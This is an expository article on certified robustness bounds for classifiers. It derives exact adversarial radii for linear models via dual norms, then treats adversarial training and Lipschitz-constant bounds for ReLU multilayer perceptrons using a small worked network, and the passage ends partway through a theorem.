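# Robustness bounds for neural networks, from linear classifiers to multilayer perceptrons

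## What it means to bound a classifier's robustness

A robustness bound for a classifier is a proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the classifier's decision. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found that deep neural networks often switch their answer when an image changes too slightly for a person to see. Testing cannot show that a network is free of this weakness, because a test covers only the changes somebody tried. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how proposed defences repeatedly withstood the attacks of their day and then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

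For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the largest perturbation size up to which the prediction provably stays the same. Neural networks have no comparable formula. The available methods either quickly compute a bound that may be far too small or run an exact search that may take far too long.

### Scores, margins and perturbations

A classifier that sorts inputs into K classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin against a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. A digit classifier has ten classes, so it has nine margins at any one input, and its decision holds while all nine are positive. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 5 to every score changes none of the margins. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*,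 count a tie as a change of decision.

A perturbation δ is a vector added to the input x, and a norm measures its size. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x contains every input x + δ for which δ has size at most ε. Three norms cover most of the literature:

| Norm | Size of δ | Ball in the plane | Dual norm | Largest −2δ₁ + δ₂ when δ has size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute entries | diamond | ℓ∞ | 2 |
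| ℓ2 | ordinary Euclidean length | disc | ℓ2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute entry | square | ℓ1 | 3 |

According to Hein and Andriushchenko, the form of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision depends on the norm. In ℓ∞ it tends to be a slight shift of every feature. In ℓ1 it is sparse and may change only one feature, and in ℓ2 it is spread out but still localised. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 includes every change of up to 0.1 per pixel. Some of these images may fall outside the valid pixel range. A bound that ignores the range still holds, because removing invalid inputs from the ball can't make the decision easier to change.

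The last two columns of the table concern the dual norm, which appears in nearly every bound. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. For example, if w = (−2, 1) and δ is measured in ℓ∞, the best δ changes each coordinate by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign. This gives δ = (−1, 1) and w·δ = 2 + 1 = 3, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. Under ℓ1, the absolute changes can add up to at most 1, so the best δ changes only the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value. This gives w·δ = 2, the ℓ∞ norm of w. Under ℓ2, the best δ points in the direction of w. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Scaling δ scales w·δ by the same factor, so within a ball of radius ε, w·δ can rise or fall by at most ε times the dual norm of w.

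### The network and the running example

An affine map takes a vector x to Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Applying one affine map after another gives another affine map, so a multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a nonlinear function σ between them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines each hidden layer as hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), starting from h₀ = x, with a last affine map without σ producing the output. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. The most common σ in work on robustness bounds is the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces each negative coordinate with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

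A network small enough to work through by hand will serve for comparing the methods. It has two inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5,  g = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

ReLU(z₁) is the score of class A and ReLU(z₂) is the score of class B, so g is the margin of A over B, and the network chooses A wherever g is positive. At the point (1, 1), the neurons receive z₁ = 1 + 1 = 2 and z₂ = −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The ReLU keeps the 2 and turns the −0.5 into 0, so g = 2 − 0 = 2 and the network chooses A. We measure distances in this example in ℓ∞, so the ball of radius ε around (1, 1) is a square with sides of length 2ε.

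The final subtraction is an affine map with weights 1 and −1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) extend this to any classifier by appending one affine layer that subtracts each rival's score from the score of the predicted class. The network's outputs are then its margins, and proving robustness means bounding them from below over the ball.

At (1, 1) the first ReLU is on and the second is off. Such a list of on and off states is called an activation pattern. While the pattern stays fixed, the network is a single affine map, because a ReLU that is on passes its input through and one that is off outputs zero. The example has four patterns.

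| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Margin g |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ |
| on | on | 3x₁ − 0.5 |
| off | on | 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 |
| off | off | 0 |

Each pattern holds on its own region of the plane, defined by linear inequalities. For example, the first row applies where x₁ + x₂ > 0 and −2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns, though usually not all of them occur. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows a network with six hidden neurons, and so 64 conceivable patterns. Only seven of these occur, and they produce only three different affine functions.

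If one activation pattern held throughout a perturbation ball, the network would be affine there and the linear theory would apply unchanged. The difficulty comes from neurons that can switch inside the ball. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort the neurons into those that stay on for every input in the ball, those that stay off, and unstable neurons, which could go either way. Within a ball of radius 0.2 around (1, 1), z₂ can move by up to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from its value of −0.5, by the dual norm. It ranges from −1.1 to 0.1, so the second neuron is unstable. The first neuron's input ranges from 1.6 to 2.4, so that neuron stays on.

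### Exact radius, certified radius and attack

The exact radius of an input is the distance to the nearest input at which the decision changes. For most networks it is unknown, so researchers bound it from below and above. A certified radius is a proved lower bound, meaning that no perturbation up to that size changes the decision. An attack searches for a perturbation that does change the decision, and its size is an upper bound if the attack succeeds. If a proof covers size 0.1 and an attack succeeds at size 0.3, the exact radius lies somewhere between. We can't tell from those two numbers alone whether the proof was loose or the attack weak. Zero is always a valid certified radius, as Weng and colleagues point out, so the challenge is to find one reasonably close to the exact radius in reasonable time.

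Many tools take a network, an input and a fixed ε, and try to decide whether the network's decision holds throughout the ball of radius ε around the input. Binary search turns these yes-or-no queries into a radius by raising ε when the tool proves robustness and lowering it when it does not, halving the interval each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this as the standard approach and applies it to 1,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a precision of 0.001. Starting from an interval of length 1, that precision takes ten queries per image. The search finds the exact radius, to within that precision, only if the tool settles every query. If the tool leaves some queries undecided, the search yields a certified radius, which may be smaller than the exact one.

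Robustness and certifiability are separate properties. Brau and colleagues note that a network may be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier's certificates, by contrast, are easy to compute but may cover only tiny perturbations.

Researchers summarize a classifier's robustness in one number by fixing ε and counting test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose classification stays the same throughout the ball. It is at least the certified accuracy, which counts only the correct inputs that have been proved robust, and at most the accuracy under attack, which counts all the correct inputs on which an attack failed.

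### Soundness and completeness

A sound method never certifies a false claim, and a complete method proves or disproves every claim if it has enough time. These definitions vary slightly between papers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses three possible answers, "holds", "violated" and "unknown". Soundness requires that "holds" is always right, while completeness requires that the method never answers "unknown" and that "violated" is always right.

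Neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone. A program that answers "unknown" for every input is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that an attack becomes a complete method, in their sense, if it declares the network robust whenever its search finds no adversarial example. It then declares the network robust at every input where it is, but also at every input where the search missed an adversarial example.

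Most fast methods are sound but incomplete. They replace the set of outputs that the network can produce over the ball with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the margins are positive everywhere on the larger set, the classifier is robust over the ball. If they are not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs that fail the test. A failure to certify is therefore not evidence that an attack exists. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), a complete method can also use these incomplete bounds through branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one until all are settled.

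### What a certificate does and does not assert

A certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a given set, but not that the answer is right. Brau and colleagues write that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong in the whole neighbourhood.

People also choose the set of inputs. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter list changes that are small in an ℓp norm, rotations, translations and changes to the internal features of an image-recognition network, and invite readers to add any other perturbation they need. They call the choice an important question but put it aside. A bound for an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 gives no guarantee for a rotation that changes any pixel value by more than 0.1.

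A ball that is too large also causes problems, because it can include images whose correct label is different. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ℓ∞ radius 0.4 and altered test images, within that radius, so that people would read a different digit. They made one set by hand and another with an automated procedure, which found the closest training image of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and used parts of it. Human labellers switched to a new digit on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier agreed with the humans on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones, and 12% is about chance level for ten digits. These results are consistent with the certificates, which guarantee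 that the classifier's answer stays the same within the radius, even where the correct answer changes.

Petersen and Zech define an adversarial example relative to a ground truth, which is roughly how a human would classify the input. The true class stays the same, but the classifier's answer becomes wrong. They also define the geometric margin, the distance from an input to the nearest one that the ground truth labels differently. If the classifier is right at x and its certified radius there exceeds the geometric margin, the certified ball contains an input from another class, and the certificate guarantees that the classifier mislabels it. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only up to the geometric margin.

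Robustness proofs normally treat a network's weights and sums as real numbers, but computers round them. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues prove that a method can be sound for the real-number network and still fail to bound the outputs of the deployed one.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these bounds comes from several kinds of work. A derivation shows that a bound is valid for every network of a given form, but not how loose it will be on a trained network. Impossibility theorems limit what any algorithm of a certain type can do in the worst case, but such an algorithm may still do better on particular networks. Exact computation measures the looseness directly, but is feasible only for small networks. Training experiments show the certified accuracy reached with a particular training method, so a poor result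 may be due to that method rather than the bound.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. To compare the tools on equal terms, the organisers run each one themselves on fixed problems with time limits. A tool earns points for a proof or a counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and a wrong verdict loses fifteen times as many points as a correct one earns. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, they accept a claimed violation only if the tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no competitor finds one. Audits address this weakness with cases designed to expose errors. A single confirmed false proof shows that a tool is unsound, but passing an audit does not prove that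 a tool is sound, because the audit covers only the cases its designers built.

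## Linear classifiers: deriving the exact radius

A two-class linear classifier has a single margin, w·x + b, and chooses the first class when that margin is positive. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the margin to w·(x + δ) + b, a difference of w·δ. This difference does not depend on x or b, so a given perturbation has the same effect on the margin at every input. The exact radius therefore depends only on the size of the margin and the most that a perturbation of unit size can lower it.

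### From Hölder's inequality to the radius

By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε can lower the margin w·x + b by at most ε‖w‖_q. The margin stays positive as long as ε is smaller than (w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, so this ratio is a certified radius.

To show that the ratio is also the exact radius, we need a perturbation that achieves the full fall. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, take

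δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1).

Since (q − 1)p = q, the p-th powers of the entries add up to ε^p, so δ has norm exactly ε. Its product with w is −ε Σ|wᵢ|^q / ‖w‖_q^(q−1), which equals −ε‖w‖_q. The cases p = 1 and p = ∞ have simpler worst perturbations, given in the table below. When ε reaches (w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, the margin hits zero, and a tie counts as a change of decision. Hence

exact radius = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖_q.

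For inputs in the other class, the absolute value of the margin takes its place. The formula assumes exact arithmetic.

Geometrically, this radius is the distance from a point to a plane, and the result is older than research on adversarial examples in deep networks. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. He wanted to find the plane that minimises the total distance to the points it misclassifies.

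At (1, 1) the running network has the margin x₁ + x₂ = 2, so w = (1, 1).

| Norm of δ | Worst δ of size ε | Dual norm of (1, 1) | Radius at (1, 1) | A nearest input with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | every coordinate moves by ε against the sign of its weight | 2 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | a step of length ε in the direction of −w | √2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| ℓ1 | one coordinate with the largest absolute weight moves by ε | 1 | 2 | (−1, 1) |

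These are the radii of the affine function x₁ + x₂, which agrees with the network at (1, 1) but not everywhere. At (0, 0) the second neuron receives 0.5 and is active, so the network's margin is −0.5 rather than 0. The network's decision therefore changes at a point closer to (1, 1) than (0, 0) is.

A perturbation larger than the radius can make the classifier confident in the wrong answer. For a classifier without a bias, Petersen and Zech use an ℓ∞ perturbation of twice the exact radius, which changes the score from w·x to −w·x and leaves the classifier as confident as before.

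### Several classes

With K classes, each class j has its own weights wⱼ and bias bⱼ. The margin of the predicted class c over j is (w_c − wⱼ)·x + b_c − bⱼ, which is again affine. The decision changes as soon as any one rival catches up, so the exact radius is the smallest of the two-class radii:

exact radius = min over j ≠ c of [(w_c − wⱼ)·x + b_c − bⱼ] / ‖w_c − wⱼ‖_q.

Hein and Andriushchenko derive the version without biases from a more general lower bound for differentiable classifiers, and note that the bound is exact for linear classifiers.

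The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the runner-up scores 2 below the predicted class and its weight difference has dual norm 2, while another class scores 3 below and its weight difference has dual norm 6. The boundary with the runner-up is at distance 2/2 = 1, and the boundary with the other class is at distance 3/6 = 0.5. An attack that targeted only the runner-up would overestimate the radius by a factor of two.

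Bounding each class's score separately replaces the norm of the difference in the denominator with ‖w_c‖_q + ‖wⱼ‖_q, which is never smaller and can be much larger. If w_c = (3, 1) and wⱼ = (2, 0), the difference is (1, 1), with ℓ1 norm 2. The separate norms are 4 and 2, which sum to 6, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is a third of the exact one. The separate bounds allow one perturbation to lower the first score as far as possible and a different one to raise the second as far as possible, but the same δ applies to both scores.

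### Pixels confined to a range

Excluding images with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 can increase the exact radius. For linear classifiers, this radius can still be computed quickly. Hein and Andriushchenko give algorithms for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms that run in O(d log d) time for d pixels.

For ℓ∞, every pixel moves by up to t in the direction that lowers the margin, stopping if it reaches 0 or 1. The total fall in the margin is piecewise linear in t, and its slope changes when a pixel reaches its limit. Sorting the pixels by their distance to the limit takes O(d log d) time, and a single pass then finds the t at which the fall equals the margin. For ℓ1, the algorithm sorts the pixels by absolute weight and moves them toward their limits one at a time, largest weight first, until the margin reaches zero. For ℓ2, each pixel moves in proportion to its weight and stops at its limit.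 If the margin is still positive with every pixel at its limit, no valid image can make that rival class win.

For example, the margin 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + 0.2 equals 0.8 at the three-pixel image (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). The first pixel has the largest weight but can fall by only 0.1.

| Norm | Radius without limits | Worst valid perturbation | Radius with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.8/4 = 0.2 | (−0.1, −0.3, +0.3) | 0.3 |
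| ℓ2 | 0.8/√6 ≈ 0.33 | (−0.1, −0.3, +0.3) | √0.19 ≈ 0.44 |
| ℓ1 | 0.8/2 = 0.4 | (−0.1, −0.6, 0) | 0.7 |

According to Hein and Andriushchenko, the main attacks of the time ignored the valid range at first and then clipped the result to it. Here, clipping the unrestricted ℓ∞ perturbation gives (−0.1, −0.2, +0.2), which lowers the margin by only 0.6 and leaves the decision unchanged.

### The effect of dimension

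*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the ℓ∞ case to explain why perturbations too small to see can have large effects. If w has n entries of average absolute size m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, and a perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the score can move by 0.5 for 100 inputs and by 50 for 10,000.

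Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of its effects cancel. If each coordinate moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change in the score is ε‖w‖₂. With 10,000 weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.5, compared with 50 for the worst-case perturbation. This fits an observation in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), that random noise seldom causes a misclassification while calculated perturbations often do.

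Goodfellow and colleagues tested logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified images. They then moved every pixel by ε = 0.25 against the correct class, according to the sign of its weight, and the error rose to 99%. For this model, no ℓ∞ perturbation of that size is stronger. About 97% of the images were therefore classified correctly but had an exact radius of at most 0.25, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The attack used a single pattern, added to all the images of one digit and subtracted from all those of the other. To a person, the pattern does not look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that 0.25 is reasonable because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits.

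However, εmn is not a radius. The margin may also grow with the number of inputs, and if it grows in proportion to n, the radius does not shrink. Petersen and Zech make the argument more precise by bounding |w·x|/‖w‖₁ above by ‖x‖₂‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. For a randomly oriented w in high dimension, ‖w‖₁ is much larger than ‖w‖₂, so the radius is small compared with the Euclidean length of x. They conclude that the perturbation is likely to be small if x has a moderate length. This condition matters for images because adding pixels of similar brightness increases the length of x in proportion to √n, the same rate at which ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ typically grows.

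*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* argues that the cause is the angle of the boundary rather than the dimension. In its two-dimensional example, many lines separate the two classes perfectly, but some are so tilted that they pass very close to the data. For two classes of equal size, the average signed Euclidean distance from the training images to the boundary is ½D cos θ, where D is the distance between the class means and θ is the angle between w and the line joining the means. At a tilt of 84 degrees, this average is about a tenth of its value for an untilted boundary.

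The same article reports results for support vector machines (SVMs), another kind of linear classifier, trained on every pair of MNIST digits. Training used 3,000 images per class and 81 strengths of ℓ2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared Euclidean length of w. The training error was lowest with weak regularisation, and the average distance from the boundary was greatest with strong regularisation. The test error was lowest in between, so the most accurate classifier had a smaller average distance than strongly regularised ones.

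Petersen and Zech prove a related result for the case where the true classes also have a linear boundary. A correctly classified input has an adversarial example if it lies farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's. They describe a classifier that labels all the data correctly because the data lie on a single line, but its boundary is tilted so that a small step off the line changes its prediction.

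These explanations seem compatible to me only once the norms are kept apart.

The tilt determines the Euclidean radius. The ℓ∞ radius is smaller by a factor that depends on the number of inputs. If all n weights have the same size, this factor is √n, or 28 for an MNIST image of 784 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues extended their explanation to deep networks, which they considered too linear to resist such perturbations.

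### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point of the ball around each training example. For a neural network, finding that point is a hard problem in itself, and in practice an attack supplies an approximation. For logistic regression the dual norm gives the answer. Let y be +1 or −1 according to the correct class. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which falls as the signed margin y(w·x + b) rises. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the signed margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

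ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this kind of formula in 2014, but their printed version also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would reward large weights on examples of class −1. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the correct form for a classifier without a bias term.

The formula resembles an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. Here, however, the term is inside the loss function, so its effect depends on the margin. If ε‖w‖₁ = 1, an L1 penalty with coefficient ε would add 1 to the loss for every example, whatever its margin.

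| Signed margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 6.002 | 0.996 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

The worst-case term and the L1 penalty are almost the same for a badly misclassified example, but when an example has a comfortable margin, the worst-case term nearly vanishes while the L1 penalty keeps pushing the weights down. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore consider the L1 penalty more pessimistic. They add that it becomes even more pessimistic with several classes, because it treats each class's score as if an attacker could perturb it independently.

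They trained maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several affine functions, on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and training stalled with an error above 5% on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) examines how worst-case training affects generalisation, meaning performance on new data. In its linear example, the worst-case loss at every input exceeds the ordinary loss by ε times the dual norm of the weights. The perturbations therefore shift the losses without making the class of possible loss functions more complex. The logistic loss lacks this constant gap, as the table shows.

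### When regularisation and robustness coincide

For support vector machines there is an exact equivalence with a penalty added outside the loss, but it concerns a different kind of perturbation. An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), which is zero once the signed margin reaches 1. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that minimising

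c‖w‖ + the sum of the hinge losses

is the same as minimising the worst-case sum of hinge losses when an adversary may move the training points by a total distance of c, measured in the dual norm. The adversary can spread this budget over many points or spend it all on one.

The proof has two steps. First, moving one point by a distance r raises its hinge loss by at most r‖w‖, so a total budget of c raises the sum by at most c‖w‖. Second, the adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget to move a misclassified point, because its hinge loss is already positive and rises by the full c‖w‖. The theorem requires that no linear classifier separates the training data so that there is a misclassified point for every choice of w and b. If the data are separable, the adversary may have to use some of the budget to reduce a point's margin to 1 before its hinge loss starts to rise. The penalised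 sum is then only an upper bound on the worst case.

The shared budget is the easiest condition to overlook. Robustness bounds and adversarial training both give every input its own ball. With a separate budget of ε per example, the worst-case hinge loss is max(1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q, 0), so the penalty is back inside the loss. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative for ordinary noise, because separate budgets allow every point to move in the worst direction at once. To cover every perturbation that a shared budget of c allows, each point needs its own budget of c, which permits a total movement of Nc across N training points. Training an SVM with penalty c‖w‖ therefore does not guarantee a radius of c at each input. The radius at an input is still its margin divided by the dual norm of w.

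The link between small weights and robustness is simpler for separable data. The classifier's smallest radius over the training set is its smallest signed margin divided by the dual norm of w. Multiplying w and b by a positive constant does not change any radius, so we can fix the smallest margin at 1. The radius is then 1 divided by the dual norm, so the most robust linear classifier is the one whose w has the smallest dual norm. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, take this result from earlier work on robust optimisation and combine it with a theorem about which classifier each training algorithm approaches.

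They conclude that ordinary training, without adversarial examples, can produce a maximally robust linear classifier. The training algorithm determines the norm in which the classifier is most robust. Gradient descent approaches the most robust classifier in ℓ2. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient at each step, does so in ℓ∞, and sign gradient descent, which changes all the weights by the same amount, does so in ℓ1. The guarantee assumes separable data, an exponential loss and sufficiently small steps. It holds only in the limit of infinite training and covers the radii at the training points, not at new inputs.

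### How fast adversarial training gets there

Having a formula for the worst-case loss does not make it quick to minimise. Feng and Paudice studied gradient descent on the ℓ∞ version of logistic regression, assuming that some linear classifier without a bias is right throughout every training ball. They proved that with any constant step size, the direction of w approaches the one that maximises

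(smallest signed margin − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂.

Earlier work by Li and colleagues had needed steps that shrink exponentially as the dimension grows.

This limit need not be the classifier with the largest ℓ∞ radius. Adversarial training first ensures that the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is classified correctly, then maximises the Euclidean distance from that ball to the decision boundary. For a single training point (2, 1) and ε = 0.5, the limit is the direction (3, 1), whose radius at that point is 7/4, while the direction (1, 0) has a radius of 2.

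The direction converges slowly to its limit. After t steps, its error is at most a constant times ln ln t / ln t, and Feng and Paudice give a two-point dataset on which the error shrinks no faster than this. That ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

The loss also behaves worse than in ordinary training, where it eventually falls at every step. For any number of steps T above a threshold, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the worst-case loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss increases infinitely often. The dataset has one point, with one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates smaller than ε. The weights on the small coordinates keep crossing zero, where the ℓ1 norm has a kink, and their combined effect outweighs the progress on the large coordinate. On any fixed dataset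 the loss still tends to zero at a rate of roughly 1/t, but the constant depends on the data, so no single rate covers every dataset.

### Why the linear case is easy

The exact radius of a linear classifier is easy to compute for two reasons. The margin has the same gradient, w, at every input, so its slope at x holds at any distance from x. The weights also give the worst perturbation directly, without a search.

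The network in the running example has these properties only near (1, 1). The second neuron's input at that point is −0.5, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can raise it by up to 3ε, so the neuron stays off up to ε = 1/6. Within that radius the margin is x₁ + x₂, which stays positive, so the linear theory certifies a radius of 1/6. In a larger ball, some inputs turn the second neuron on. For those inputs the margin is 3x₁ − 0.5, with gradient (3, 0), so lowering x₂ no longer reduces it.

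## Multilayer perceptrons: bounds from the norms of the weight matrices

When neurons can switch on and off, the margin has no single gradient, but its steepness is still limited. The Lipschitz constant L of the margin is the largest ratio of change in margin to change in input, over all pairs of inputs. If the margin at x is m, a perturbation of size ε leaves a margin of at least m − Lε, so m/L is a certified radius. For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of w and m/L is the exact radius. For a multilayer perceptron, m/L may be smaller than the exact radius, because the steepest slope may occur far from x. Replacing L with an upper bound also gives a certified radius, but a smaller one.

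### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest upper bound treats the layers one at a time. An affine map Wx + b turns a difference δ between two inputs into Wδ. The matrix norm ‖W‖ is the largest size that Wδ can have when δ has size 1. In ℓ∞, ‖W‖ is the largest row sum of absolute weights. In ℓ2, it is the largest singular value of W. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose approximates this value quickly.

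ReLU never increases a distance, since |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| ≤ |a − b| for any two numbers. A perturbation of size ε therefore has size at most ‖W₁‖ε after the first layer, at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ε after the second, and so on. For a network with K affine maps, the last of which outputs the margin,

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

This bound goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which also gave adversarial examples their name. Scaman and Virmaux, in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), know of no earlier source. Szegedy and colleagues computed the ℓ2 norms of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. The norms lie between 2.75 and 11, but their product is about 790,000, even without the network's normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues suggest penalising the norms during training to make the bound smaller.

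In the running example, the rows of the first matrix are (1, 1) and (−2, 1), with absolute sums 2 and 3, so its ℓ∞ norm is 3. The final subtraction has weights 1 and −1, so its norm is 2, and the product of the two norms is 6. The margin at (1, 1) is 2, so the certified radius is 2/6 = 1/3, twice the 1/6 from the linear theory.

Listing the activation patterns gives the exact constant. The margin's gradient is (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, −1) or (0, 0), depending on the pattern, and the ℓ1 norms of these vectors are 2, 3, 3 and 0. The largest norm is L = 3, so the certified radius at (1, 1) rises to 2/3.

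### Why the product is too large

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives two reasons for the gap. The direction a layer stretches most may be one the previous layer cannot produce, and ReLUs tend to shrink distances.

Both causes appear in the running example. The first layer triples an ℓ∞ perturbation only when x₁ and x₂ move by ε in opposite directions, which moves z₂ by 3ε and leaves z₁ unchanged. The last layer doubles a change only when the two hidden neurons move by equal amounts in opposite directions. No perturbation meets both conditions, so none moves the margin by 6ε. The product also includes the weights of neurons whose ReLUs are off. Near (1, 1) the second neuron outputs 0 and the margin has slope 2, but the factor of 3 comes from that neuron's weights.

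*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case with two neurons in sequence, y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, while the product of the weight norms is a million.

Scaman and Virmaux analysed how the misalignment accumulates with depth. By the chain rule, the matrix of a ReLU network's derivatives at an input is

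W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} · … · D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. In ℓ2, the product of norms is exact only if each D turns the most stretched output direction of one layer into the direction that the next layer stretches most. Zeroing coordinates can do this only to a limited extent. For two random directions in a very wide layer, the best possible alignment is 1/π, where 1 would be perfect. If each layer stretches one random direction far more than the rest, the product is too large by a factor of about π per activation layer. For five affine maps, and so four activation layers, that is a factor of about 100.

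They also measured the gap on trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With so few inputs, a grid search finds a value close to the true constant. SeqLip, their refinement of the product, splits the network at each activation layer and searches for the on/off pattern that gives the largest norm there.

| Affine maps | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid search |
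|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The deepest network is less than three times as steep as the shallowest, but its product of norms is almost 600 times as large. For a version of AlexNet with different weights, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 36 million and a SeqLip estimate of 5.5 million, but no one could compute the true Lipschitz constant for comparison.

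Part of the gap comes from how the weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, but can change the product of the norms. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the product arbitrarily large for any ReLU network. Rescaling can also reduce the product. In the running example, dividing the first neuron's incoming weights by 2 and the second's by 3 lowers the first layer's norm to 1. The output weights become 2 and −3, with norm 5, so the product falls from 6 to 5 and the certified radius at (1, 1) rises from 1/3 to 2/5.

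### The largest gradient within a ball

Even the exact global Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point in the input space. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Those transitions would determine its global constant, however far they were from the input x. The main theorem in their paper uses only the gradients near x.

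Write mⱼ for the margin of the predicted class c over class j, and let Lⱼ(R) be the largest dual norm of its gradient within the ball of radius R around x. The theorem gives the certified radius

max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of mⱼ(x) / Lⱼ(R) }.

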